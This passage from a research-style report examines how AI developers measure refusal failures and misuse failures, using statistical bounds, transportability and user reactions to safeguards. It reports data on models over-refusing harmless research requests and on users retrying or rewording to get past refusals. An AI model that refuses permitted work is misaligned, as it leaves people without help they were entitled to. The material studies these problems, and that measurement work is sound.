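The overall refusal rate is a poor guide to safety here. Opus 4.7 refused more often than Opus 4.6, but both refused dual-use prompts at the same rate, so nearly all the extra refusals were of harmless research requests. Grok refused less often overall than GPT-5.5 and distinguished better between benign and dual-use requests.

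Weidener and colleagues rank the models on this ability by subtracting the benign refusal rate from the dual-use refusal rate. This treats every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct. But those prompts have a legitimate research context, and a scientist developing a treatment for a toxin might send one, so the dual-use rate mixes correct refusals with refusal failures in unknown proportions. The benign rate measures refusal failures fairly directly, because a design for binding an ordinary human protein carries little risk whoever asks.

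Refusals can also distort other measurements. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test in which models screened 200 stand-in sequences, half of them harmless and half representing toxins. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to assess 18 of the harmless ones and 71 of the toxins. Its accuracy therefore describes only the 111 sequences it assessed, of which just 29 represented toxins.

Developers adjust these settings often. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false positives, while continuing to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. If most of the people blocked had legitimate purposes, refusal failures fell by about that much. The 85% figure gives no information about misuse failures, for the same reason that the totals in the security assistant's log gave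 none.

### Cases where someone has established the intent

Investigating individual accounts can supply the intent labels that logs lack. Anthropic's Safeguards team, for example, combines policy enforcement with threat intelligence, the study of the people and groups behind attacks. Suppose investigators confirm that 200 of the security assistant's 1,000 malicious requests came from criminals, and that the assistant answered 150 of those 200. The misuse failure rate among the confirmed cases is then 75%. If nothing is known about the other 800, the rate for all malicious requests could be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

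The confirmed cases are unlikely to be typical. An account that keeps running into refusals may attract attention, which would make the assistant look stricter than it is. If investigators instead work backwards from successful attacks, they will mostly find requests that the assistant answered. The developer can still send the 200 requests to each new version of the model and see whether it answers fewer, though this comparison covers only the kind of criminal who gets caught.

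Verified-access programmes collect evidence about the person instead of the prompt. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to checking who may use the most sensitive capabilities, and reports plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. The same request gets different answers at different levels of access. In OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), a user asks for a working demonstration of an attack on a published flaw. The default version of GPT-5.5 blocks the request or offers defensive help, while the version for verified defenders writes the demonstration. The verified version declines to try the attack on a live target, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for specialists under stricter checks, will try it.

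A refusal rate measured on the default version cannot be carried to verified customers, because the safeguards differ and an S node points at the response. The verification programmes create a population in which nearly every request is legitimate, as in the student competition, so almost any refusal of permitted work there is a refusal failure. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* warns approved users that they may still encounter such refusals. But the rate among verified professionals may not hold for legitimate users outside the programme, such as students and hobbyists, who ask different questions and face stricter safeguards.

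Verification establishes a person's identity and occupation, but a company can only infer their intent from these. Someone with a genuine job can still misuse access. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page for its programme for vetted customers, says that the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Anthropic's programme also bars requests with stated malicious intent at every level of access, but this rule catches only people who state their intent.

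Verification also changes who uses the default version. If 60% of the security assistant's legitimate requests moved to a verified version and no malicious ones did, 399,600 legitimate and 1,000 malicious requests would remain. The malicious share would rise from 0.1% to 0.25%. The company could then make the default version stricter with less harm to legitimate users, because fewer of them would still be using it.

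### The cost of guessing intent

A company can also look for signs of bad intent in an account's history, such as a run of requests about other people's systems. Suppose a detector flags 90% of malicious accounts and 1% of legitimate ones. If 1,000 of a million accounts are malicious, it flags 900 of them along with 9,990 legitimate accounts. Suspending every flagged account would punish about eleven legitimate users for each malicious one. If staff reviewed the accounts first, most of those legitimate users would avoid suspension, but strangers would read their conversations.

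The detector's output can be used to estimate how many users are malicious, with the formula that corrected a judge model's verdicts in different languages:

malicious share = (flagged share − 1%) / (90% − 1%)

With 1.089% of accounts flagged, this gives the correct 0.1%. But if the detector really flags 1.05% of legitimate accounts and the company believes the figure is 1%, the estimate rises to 0.16%, more than 50% too high. When malicious users are rare, a small error in the rate for legitimate users causes a large error in the estimate. The 90% rate for malicious accounts is uncertain too, because the company can measure it only on those it has already identified.

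Most of the privacy loss falls on people with legitimate purposes, since they make up nearly all the users. Anthropic asks individuals who apply to its programme for a government photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. It also requires participants, except some organizations, to let it retain their data. Since October 2026, OpenAI has required individual members of its programme to have a paid plan, stronger account security and a physical security key.

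Some professionals cannot accept such terms. Courts and lawyers are often not allowed to send case files to an outside company, so Kucherenko and colleagues chose small models that run on a user's own computer. These models have no account history or identity check to draw on, so a lawyer can only state their role, and in that study doing so made refusal more likely.

### Grading the answer by its possible harm

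A developer can avoid judging the user by judging the answer instead. In Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI researchers describe how they changed the training of GPT-5 in this way. Earlier models learned to comply fully or refuse according to the intent that the prompt implied. The new policy asks whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. During training, each answer earns

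reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. A complete set of dangerous instructions earns nothing because its safety score is 0. A safe answer that explains the general principles, or suggests a lawful alternative, can still earn a good reward.

Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in training method. They also compared GPT-5 with the older o3, which differs from it in many other ways. The tests used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. In both comparisons, the model trained with the new method gave safer answers to dual-use prompts, and GPT-5's safety score on them was 9 points higher than o3's. On openly malicious prompts, the two models that differed only in training method scored about the same, though the one trained with the new method scored slightly lower on prompts about illegal activity.

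Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, also compared the models on 2,000 of the prompts. They rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of pairs and o3 more helpful in 32%. GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less serious on a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risk, where 14.7% of them carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

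Under this policy, intent has almost no direct effect on failure. It still counts when a user states a wish to do harm, but that statement is in the prompt. A developer can therefore go back to replaying real prompts and scoring the answers, and can carry the resulting rate of unsafe answers to any population whose prompts it can sample.

That rate measures something different from misuse failures. The policy may permit an answer that is enough for a criminal who already knows the rest, or forbid one that a professional needs. In Yuan and colleagues' example, a user asks for the electrical details needed to set off a pyrotechnic material at a distance. GPT-5 withholds the figures and refers the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data. This is a success under the policy, but if the user is a licensed fireworks technician, it is a refusal failure under the definition that depends on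 intent. A developer could report fewer failures after adopting the policy only because such cases no longer count.

It is also hard to judge how much detail is safe. Uppaal and colleagues' model grader marked 58% of high-level answers to dual-use requests as unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers and 19% of answers that first turned the request into a safer task. High-level answers could still reveal weak points or useful strategies. The exact percentages are uncertain because the grader's harm scores on dual-use answers differed from the human average by 0.78 on a scale of 0 to 3, while a single person's typically differed by 0.56.

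*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes weighing several properties of a request, including how much it would help an attacker, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users are likely to make it. The last property still depends on users' unknown intentions, but it is an estimate for everyone who makes the request instead of a guess about one person.

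A rough estimate of the share of malicious requesters may be enough. If one requester in a thousand is malicious, answering does more good than harm as long as the harm from helping that person is less than 999 times the benefit to a legitimate user. If one in a hundred is malicious, the limit is 99 times. The harm from helping someone read log files is probably far below both limits, and the harm from giving instructions for a biological weapon is far above both, so the company would make the same decision at either share. Its uncertainty about intent matters most for requests between the two limits.

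## What can be concluded when an important user trait is unmeasured?

Intent is hard to measure because some users conceal it, but other traits usually go unmeasured because of gaps in data collection. The tests may have skipped a group of users, the panel's questionnaire may have omitted a question, or nobody may have surveyed the public. Without the missing data, the developer cannot calculate the target failure rate exactly, but can often calculate a range for it. Stronger assumptions give a narrower range.

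### Bounds that assume nothing about the missing group

A bound is an interval that must contain the target rate under the stated assumptions. Suppose the health assistant's tests left out questions about pregnancy, which make up 3% of conversations in the target population, and the assistant fails in 2% of the other 97%. The untested conversations might all succeed or all fail, so the target rate lies between these two values:

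- lowest: 0.97 × 2% + 0.03 × 0% = 1.94%
- highest: 0.97 × 2% + 0.03 × 100% = 4.94%

The bound is 3 points wide, the same as the untested share. It assumes that the 2% holds in the target for the kinds of conversation the developer tested. The same calculation gave the range of 15% to 95% for the security assistant's misuse failures, with the 800 unidentified malicious requests as the missing group.

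*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. Statistical imprecision shrinks as a sample grows, while an identification problem remains at any sample size. Another million conversations about other topics would make the 2% more precise but leave the 3 points unchanged. Reducing the 3 points would require some conversations about pregnancy.

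A bound can be enough to make a decision. If the company has promised a failure rate below 5%, it has kept that promise no matter how badly the assistant handles pregnancy. If the limit is 3%, the assistant would have to fail in more than about 35% of pregnancy conversations to exceed it, because (3% − 1.94%) / 0.03 ≈ 35%.

The developer can narrow the range by assuming that the missing group is similar to a tested one. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) describes Manski and Pepper's proposal to assume a limit on how much two groups' rates differ, instead of assuming that the rates are equal. If the developer accepts that the failure rate for pregnancy questions is within 10 percentage points of the 6% for lay users, that rate is at most 16%, and the target rate is between 1.94% and 2.42%.

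If such limits contradict each other, at least one of the assumptions behind them is false. Suppose the assistant's previous version failed in 20% of pregnancy conversations, and the developer also assumes that the update changed this rate by at most 3 points. The rate would then be at least 17%, which contradicts a maximum of 16%.

Manski calls the trade-off the "Law of Decreasing Credibility": the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the conclusion.

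### A trait recorded on the panel but not in the target

Sometimes the developer knows the failure rate for each group but not how common the groups are in the target population. If specialists fail 1% of the time and lay users 6%, any mixture of the two has a rate between 1% and 6%. If the developer can argue that lay users hold between 50% and 80% of the conversations, the range narrows to between 3.5% and 5%.

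*Sensitivity analysis for an unobserved moderator* (Nguyen, Ebnesajjad and colleagues, 2016) applies this approach to a trial of counselling and nicotine patches for smokers in treatment for drug or alcohol dependence. The treatment cut smoking by about ten cigarettes a day on average, but less among people with more severe cigarette addiction. The trial recorded an addiction score from 1 to 5, with an average of 4.05, but the national survey that represented the target population did not record this score.

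The researchers assumed that the target population's average score was between 3 and 5. The estimated reduction was 9.87 cigarettes a day at an average of 3 and 5.13 at an average of 5, the top of the scale. Even at 5, the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.28 to 7.98 fewer cigarettes a day. So if the researchers' model of the effect is right, the treatment works in the target population whatever its average score, but the size of the benefit is much less certain.

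The missing trait can also turn out to matter little. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* (Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues, 2018) used simulated data modelled on an HIV trial to estimate how much a newer treatment would raise patients' counts of CD4 cells, a measure of immune strength. The share of the target population with severely weakened immune systems was unknown, but varying it from 20% to 60% moved the estimated gain only from 36.2 to 39.3 cells per millilitre.

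### A trait recorded nowhere

When neither population's data include the trait, the developer can run a sensitivity analysis, which means recalculating the target rate for a range of assumed values. Suppose that having several chronic illnesses multiplies a user's failure rate by k, and that a share p of the panel's conversations and p* of the target's come from such users. If r is the failure rate for everyone else, the panel's rate is r × [1 + (k − 1)p] and the target's is r × [1 + (k − 1)p*]. Dividing one by the other removes r:

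target rate = source rate × [1 + (k − 1)p*] / [1 + (k − 1)p]

With a source rate of 2%, k = 5, p = 0.1 and p* = 0.5, the target rate is 2% × 3 / 1.4, or about 4.3%.

The developer can also work backwards from a safety limit. If R is the limit divided by the source rate, the target reaches the limit when

p* = R × p + (R − 1) / (k − 1)

For a source rate of 2% and p = 0.1, the formula gives these shares:

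| Failure rate multiplied by | Share of target that brings the rate to 3% | Share of target that brings the rate to 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | impossible |
| 3 | 40% | 70% |
| 5 | 28% | 45% |
| 10 | 21% | 31% |

The developer then has to judge whether such values are plausible. A health survey might show how many people in the target population have several illnesses, and a small test might show roughly how much more often the assistant fails them.

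Without such data, the developer can compare the hidden trait with a measured one. In the health example, lay users meet failures six times as often as specialists, and their share of conversations rises from 20% on the panel to 70% among the public, which multiplies the failure rate by 2.25. Going from 2% to a limit of 3% takes a factor of only 1.5, so a hidden trait considerably weaker than expertise would break the limit, and the developer cannot rule this out. Reaching a limit of 5% would take a factor of 2.5, so a hidden trait would have to matter more than expertise to break it.

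This argument has a weakness, because an unmeasured trait may affect the failure rate more than any measured one. Unmeasured traits can also combine, so two independent traits that each multiplied the rate by 1.6 would together multiply it by 2.56.

Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026) develop the same idea for treatment effects in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*. They prove that, if the hidden trait changes the effect linearly, the error in a transported effect equals how strongly the trait changes the effect multiplied by how much the trait's average differs between the populations after adjustment for measured traits. The failure-rate example has the same structure. The AI fails 5.7 points more often for users with several illnesses than for others, and their share is 0.4 higher in the target population. Multiplying 5.7 by 0.4 gives the 2.3-point gap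 between 4.3% and 2%.

Asiaee and colleagues also define a "robustness value", the minimum strength a hidden trait would need to overturn a conclusion. They measure strength by multiplying the share of the remaining variation in the treatment's effect that the trait explains by the share of the remaining difference in who joins the trial that it explains. In their example, reversing the sign of an effect takes a product of 0.04, while age, the strongest measured trait, reaches 0.02. A hidden trait could reach twice age's product by being 1.4 times as strong as age on each share.

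The result depends heavily on how strong the unmeasured trait's influence is assumed to be. In Asiaee and colleagues' simulations, the range for the error never included the true value when the assumed strength was too low, and always did once it reached the real strength. They also warn that the range may be too wide or too narrow if the trait's influence isn't linear. Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results*, offers similar measures without assuming any particular form for that influence, and also analyzes extreme scenarios. According to *Sensitivity Analysis when Generalizing Causal Effects from Multiple Studies* (2025), Huang's version of the robustness value gives the strength a trait would need to bias the estimate by a chosen percentage.

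A developer who combines a sensitivity analysis with reweighting can correct for the same difference twice. Suppose that 5% of specialists and 30% of lay users have several illnesses, in both the panel and the public. Users with several illnesses account for 10% of the panel's conversations. Once the developer reweights the panel to 70% lay users, they account for 22.5%, the same as in the public, so the reweighted rate of 4.5% is already correct. If the developer then used the formula with p = 0.1 and p* = 0.225, the reported rate would be 6.1%, which is too high.

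Nguyen and colleagues made a related mistake in their 2016 paper, which extended their method to traits that even the trial had not recorded. They withdrew the extension in their 2018 paper because the calculation depends on the hidden trait's average in the reweighted trial, which they call an "obscure quantity" that nobody could sensibly guess. Asiaee and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the imbalance as what remains among people who share the same measured traits.

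### When a proxy helps and when it misleads

In the example just given, expertise worked as a proxy for illness. Reweighting by expertise removed the whole error because, within each expertise group, illness was equally common in both populations.

Adjusting for a proxy can also move the estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the assistant fails in 1% of conversations on computers and 5% on phones, regardless of the user's age, and the developer records age but not device. Half of the panel's conversations come from older people. On the panel, 40% of younger people's conversations and 10% of older people's take place on phones, so the failure rate is 2.0%. In the target population, 70% of conversations come from older people, and phones account for 80% of younger people's conversations and 40% of older people's, so the true rate is 3.1%. Reweighting the panel by age gives more weight to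 older panel members, who rarely used phones, so the forecast falls to 1.8%, which is further from the true rate than the unadjusted 2.0%.

In a 2016 paper, Nguyen and colleagues simulated a trial and a target population that had higher values of two traits, one measured and one unmeasured, each of which increased the treatment's effect. When the model of the unmeasured trait's influence was wrong, weighting by the measured trait reduced the error if the two traits were positively correlated and increased it if they were negatively correlated. A developer who doesn't know the sign of the correlation therefore can't tell whether weighting reduces the error.

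Developers increasingly use language models to infer traits from text. These labels are also proxies, and Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that on their own they give no information about how common a trait is. For example, a model that flags 30% of conversations as coming from users with several illnesses might be flagging 30% of the ill and 30% of the healthy, in which case the true share could be anything. Repeating the question or asking several models doesn't solve the problem, because the answers may be wrong in the same cases.

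The label becomes useful once the developer has checked the model against known cases. Suppose the check shows that it flags at least 80% of users with several illnesses and correctly leaves at least 90% of the others unflagged. With w for the flagged share, a for the 80% and b for the 90%, Chen and colleagues' bounds are

(w + b − 1) / b ≤ true share ≤ w / a

For a flagged share of 30%, the true share lies between 22% and 37.5%. With k = 5 and p = 0.1 as before, the sensitivity formula then gives a target failure rate between 2.7% and 3.6%. These ranges hold only if the model works at least that well in the target, which is itself an assumption about transport.

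Recording which model gave which label can also narrow the range. When Chen and colleagues combined three models that labelled text as toxic, using each model's separate answers gave a range about half as wide as counting votes did.

### Bounds from a selection diagram

Partial transportability means deriving bounds from a selection diagram when the data can't determine a single target rate. In a simple case, such as the example with two tasks, this needs only arithmetic. Specialists encountered failures in 0.5% of conversations about symptoms and 1.5% of those about medicines, while lay users encountered them in 4% and 12%, respectively. Suppose the developer knows that specialists hold 30% of the public's conversations but not which tasks people bring. The S node at the task is then unresolved, so each group's rate can be anywhere between its rates for the two tasks. The public's rate lies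 between 0.3 × 0.5% + 0.7 × 4% = 2.95% and 0.3 × 1.5% + 0.7 × 12% = 8.85%.

Hidden common causes make the calculation harder, because many different mechanisms could have produced the same data. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives a general method for calculating the worst case. The method relies on the fact that when every variable has only a few values, a limited set of models can reproduce anything the true mechanism could do. For example, if the input and outcome are both yes-or-no, each case must respond in one of four ways: the outcome is always yes, always no, the same as the input, or the opposite of it.

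The method searches all combinations of these responses for the one with the highest error in the target. Each combination must reproduce the source data exactly, and every variable without an S node must behave the same way in both populations. In an example from Jalaldoust and colleagues, a classifier had error rates of 11% and 6% in two source populations. The target shared the outcome's mechanism with one source and the input's mechanism with the other. Neither source alone determined the target's error rate, but together they showed it was at most 18%.

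Low error rates in the sources do not guarantee a low worst-case error rate in the target. In another example, a classifier that relied on a variable with an S node had error rates of 1% and 4% in the sources, but 49% in one possible target and 90% in the worst. A second classifier, which relied on a variable that behaved the same way everywhere, had error rates of 3% and 5% in the sources and never did worse than about 5%. A developer who compared only source error rates would have chosen the first classifier.

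The same reasoning applies to the two assistants whose diagram had no transport formula. Every logged conversation in the target failed, and half of the users chose assistant A. Nobody knows how A would have done with the other half, so its failure rate if everyone used it is between 50% and 100%. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) calls an effect partially transportable if the available data and the diagram confine it to a range narrower than 0% to 100%, so A's effect is partially transportable even without a formula.

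For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues represent the unknown mechanisms with neural networks and search for the worst case step by step. They tested this on simulated data and on images of handwritten digits whose colour was a misleading clue. A search that stops too early will give a worst case that is too low, so the result is less certain than the exact calculation for a small diagram. The bound also depends on a correct diagram, and a missing S node can make it too narrow.

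### Groups with too few conversations

A group that appears in the source can still contribute a lot of uncertainty. Suppose the developer scores 50 conversations with users over 80 and finds no failures. If the true rate were 6%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 4.5%, so the data cannot comfortably rule out a rate of about 6%, which is roughly the 95% upper limit. When no failures are seen, a common shortcut for this limit is 3 divided by the number of conversations.

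If these users hold 40% of the target's conversations, they could add between 0 and 0.4 × 6% = 2.4 percentage points to the overall failure rate. If the other 60% of conversations fail 2% of the time, they add 0.6 × 2% = 1.2 points, so the target rate is between 1.2% and 3.6%. A developer who treated the zero as these users' true failure rate would report 1.2%.

More data of the same kind would narrow this gap, unlike the gap left by the missing pregnancy conversations. If 240 conversations with users over 80 produced no failures, the upper limit on their failure rate would be 1.25%, and the group would account for only half a percentage point of uncertainty.

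Having many small groups makes the problem worse. With ten groups of 50 conversations, each with its own 95% upper limit, the chance that at least one true rate is above its limit can be as high as 40%. To keep that chance at 5%, the developer needs a higher limit for each group. For a group with zero failures in 50 conversations, the limit rises from about 6% to about 10%.

Measuring rare and severe failures by random sampling takes a very large number of answers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that approaches the rare event in steps. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a model writes an extremely long answer. The method takes 100 prompts and keeps the 10 with the longest answers, then generates 100 similar prompts whose answers are all at least as long as the shortest of those 10, and repeats. If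 after three rounds 20 of the latest 100 answers pass the developer's threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. This takes about 400 answers, while random sampling would take about 15,000 to find three cases.

Eshra and colleagues applied the method to excessive length and repetition in ten open models, and to excessive length alone in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They obtained estimates with as few as 200 evaluations. Ordinary red teaming, in which testers search for prompts that cause failures, can also find extreme cases but does not show how likely they are.

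The probabilities apply to an artificial set of prompts, made by turning random numbers into sequences of words. The estimates varied substantially from one set to another, and Eshra and colleagues say they do not show how common the behaviour is in real use. The method also needs a score that rises gradually towards the failure, as length does, so it would be hard to use for a failure that either happens or doesn't. It can estimate a rate in the source much more precisely, but applying that rate to real users requires the same assumptions as before.

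### Are bounds too wide to be useful?

Statisticians have long objected that bounds are too wide. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Cochran used worst-case bounds for surveys with missing answers in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often very conservative. Manski quotes Cochran's later view that such worst-case values were too large to be useful, and replies that when credible assumptions leave a wide range, researchers should accept that they cannot draw a stronger conclusion. A single number would look more useful only because readers could not see the assumption behind it.

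A wide bound also shows which missing measurement matters most. In the two-task example, the public's failure rate was between 2.95% and 8.85%, a range of 5.9 percentage points. Finding out which tasks specialists bring would narrow that range by 0.3 points, and finding out which tasks lay users bring would narrow it by 5.6, so the developer should survey lay users first. Likewise, in the medical examples, measuring addiction in the smokers' target population would have been worthwhile, but measuring immune suppression in the HIV population would have changed little.

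Bounds can also help a developer choose between a large, poor sample and a small, good one. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) discusses this problem. Suppose the developer can either invite 10,000 users to submit their conversations for scoring, knowing that 30% will decline, or pay for a random sample of 300 with nobody missing. The conversations of those who decline might all be failures or all successes, so the large sample leaves a range of possible failure rates 30 percentage points wide. The small sample has a margin of error of about 1.6 points if the failure rate is 2%.

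Manski also argues that a decision maker need not settle on one value within the bounds. One rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best option is smallest. Suppose a good answer to a pregnancy question is worth 1 unit, a failure is worth −4, and blocking the topic is worth 0. Answering is better than blocking if the failure rate is below 20%. If the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, answering could be up to 4 units per conversation worse than blocking, and blocking could be at most 1 unit worse than answering, so minimax regret means blocking the topic. If the developer can justify assuming the rate is at most 16%, answering is better at every possible rate. A small test could settle the question without that assumption, because 14 pregnancy conversations without a failure would put the 95% upper limit at 19%, just below the 20% threshold.

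## What happens when users change their behaviour in response to the system?

If the health assistant blocked questions about pregnancy, some users would reword them to avoid the block, and others would take them to another assistant. The share of conversations about pregnancy would then depend on the system. A developer who estimates the mix of users and prompts from past traffic assumes that the new system won't change that mix.

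In the selection diagram for the health assistant, no arrow ran from the model to the user's expertise or task, so do(m) dropped out of the weights. If users react to the model, the diagram needs such an arrow, and do(m) has to stay:

P*(failure | do(m)) = Σ_z P(failure | do(m), z) × P*(z | do(m))

Here z is a kind of user and prompt. The developer can measure the first factor before release. The second is the mix of users and prompts that the new model will attract, which nobody can observe until people use it. Current traffic shows only the mix under the old model.

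Suppose some specialists find the health assistant too basic and leave, so their share of conversations falls from 30% to 20%. The failure rate becomes 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 6% = 5.0% instead of the forecast 4.5%, even though the panel's rate for each group was correct.

### Theories of people who react

Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy because people's decisions depend on the policy in force. An AI company would make this mistake if it saw few attempts at fraud in its logs and concluded that it didn't need its fraud filter, since the filter may be the reason so few people try.

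*Strategic Classification* (2015), by Moritz Hardt and co-authors, models such reactions as a game. One player, the Jury, publishes a rule for classifying people. The other, the Contestant, changes people's features wherever a favourable result is worth more than the change costs. The Jury wants the rule that is most accurate after those changes.

Suppose a company gives fuller answers to accounts with a trust score of at least 50. In past data, legitimate accounts all scored 55 or more and malicious ones 40 or less, so the rule made no errors. Once people know the rule, malicious users are willing to raise their scores by up to 20 points, so those who started at 30 or more can qualify for fuller answers. A threshold of 61 would exclude all malicious users, but a legitimate user with a score of 55 would have to earn six more points.

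If the costs of changing features follow no special pattern, computing even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption, no fast method can always find even a local optimum.

Performative prediction covers reactions of any kind, including those of people who aren't trying to beat a rule. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), the 2020 framework assumes that the data change smoothly with the model, whereas strategic classification models what each person wants. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that it brings about,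 so retraining it on those data changes nothing.

A published failure rate can have a stable point too. Suppose users check answers more carefully when the developer publishes a higher rate of uncaught errors, so that publishing r% leads to an actual rate of (3 − 0.5r)%. If the developer publishes 1%, the actual rate is 2.5%. Publishing 2.5% lowers it to 1.75%, and publishing 1.75% raises it to 2.125%. The figures settle at 2%, where the published and actual rates agree.

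With a stronger reaction, the process may never settle. If publishing a rate of r% led to an actual rate of (5 − 1.5r)%, the stable point would still be 2%, but a developer who first published 1.9% and then republished each new rate would get 2.15%, then 1.775%, then 2.34%, moving further from 2% each time. Perdomo and colleagues prove a similar result for retraining, which reaches a stable point if the model's influence on the data is weak enough. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that suitably regularized retraining can also converge under strong influence if the data contain a stable signal. It converges to the signal's direction, which is less useful to someone who needs to know the size of a rate.

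A stable point is not necessarily a good one. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) explains that the model with the lowest loss on the data its own use produces never does worse than a stable model and may do better. In the example, 2% is stable, but an assistant that asked users to confirm every dose might leave fewer errors uncaught. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of the field, describes an extension in which people lose trust in a model that makes inaccurate predictions, which changes how they respond to it.

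### Five tries at a safeguard

Suppose a safeguard stops 90% of malicious requests. If a user who gets a refusal tries again, up to five times, and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance of getting through at least once is

1 − 0.9^5 = 41%

Among 1,000 such users, about 410 would succeed. They would make about 4,095 attempts in all, because those who succeed stop early, so the success rate in the log would still be 10% per attempt. That is a correct misuse failure rate per request, but the share of users who get help is about four times as high.

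Attempts are rarely independent. If the safeguard always gave the same verdict on the same request, repeating it would not help, and 10% of users would get through. If it instead let a fifth of requests through half the time and always stopped the rest, a single attempt would still succeed 10% of the time, but only 0.2 × (1 − 0.5^5) = 19% of users would succeed within five attempts. Users who learned from each refusal could do better than the 41% expected from five independent attempts.

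The developer can't distinguish these cases by testing single attempts, so they have to test whole sequences. If attempts are independent, a safeguard has to stop about 99% of them to keep the chance of at least one success in five tries below 5%.

Persistence changes the mix when we count requests, and the group-specific rate when we count people. Suppose the security assistant's 1,000 malicious requests came from 1,000 different people, and each person now tries up to five times. The malicious share of traffic would rise from 0.1% to 0.4%, and the failure rate per malicious person would rise from 10% to 41%.

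### Retrying, rewording and giving up

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured how people react to refusals, using 354,127 logged conversations from 2023 to 2025 with 15 models. The method depends on the randomness in models' answers. For example, a version of GPT-4 Turbo received the same request, word for word, in ten conversations, and refused it nine times and answered it once. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message after a refusal with how often they did so after an answer to a very similar request.

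Comparisons of whether users continue after a refusal or another reply have to use similar requests, because people who send risky ones tend to leave early whatever the reply. Users of one model, Koala-13B, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but only about 3 points less likely after adjustment for the content of the request.

Kireyev had enough data for 13 combinations of model and traffic. A refusal lowered the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 points in seven of them and had no clear effect in the other six. For the same version of GPT-4o, the share fell by 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 points in a sample of riskier requests, so the response to a refusal depends on the users as well as the model.

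Most users who continued after a refusal kept pursuing the same request. Of the follow-up messages that contained text, 58% repeated or reworded the request, and another 20% escalated with tactics meant to get around the refusal. Only 6.5% of follow-ups to an answer used such tactics. In one group, which used GPT-3.5 Turbo, refusals even appeared to make users more likely to continue, by an estimated 8.2 percentage points, although the interval ran from −5.9 to 22.2. Kireyev attributes this to persistent users who treated a refusal as an obstacle.

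Users who reword their requests or give up change the mix of requests, and giving up can make a system look better than it is. Suppose users send 100,000 requests a month. The model wrongly refuses 30% of the 10,000 that concern medicines and 1% of the rest, so its overall rate of wrongful refusals is 3.9%. If the 3,000 people refused help with medicines never ask again, next month's overall rate is 3.1%, even though the rate for each kind of request is unchanged.

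Kireyev's data come from research sites that attract enthusiasts and testers, so these effects may be larger or smaller in commercial products. The study also records only whether the conversation continued, so its data do not distinguish users who left for good from those who came back the next day.

### Learning to use the system

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) tested whether old prompts predict how well people will do with a new model. In December 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 1,893 people to one of three versions of OpenAI's image generators and asked them to reproduce a target picture, making at least ten attempts. People using the newer DALL-E 3 came closer to the target than those using DALL-E 2.

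The researchers then ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3, which produced only 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from people writing different prompts once they saw what the newer model could do. A developer who had replayed old prompts would have forecast about half of the real gain. Having GPT-4 rewrite the prompts removed 58% of the improvement.

Users also become more skilled over months. Anthropic's Economic Index report (2026) used a million conversations from one week in February to compare people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrow task, and about 4 after also adjusting for model, type of use and country.

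These figures compare different people at one time, so they can't show that anyone improved. Early adopters may have been more skilled from the start, and people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude, as Anthropic acknowledges. Following the same users from their first week would distinguish learning from these explanations.

Failure rates also vary with users' expertise in the subject. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Novices had a success that could be verified from the transcript, such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level and above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up in 19% of cases and the others in 5% to 7%. The comparison adjusts for the kind and value of the work, but Claude rated both expertise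 and success from the same transcript, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert.

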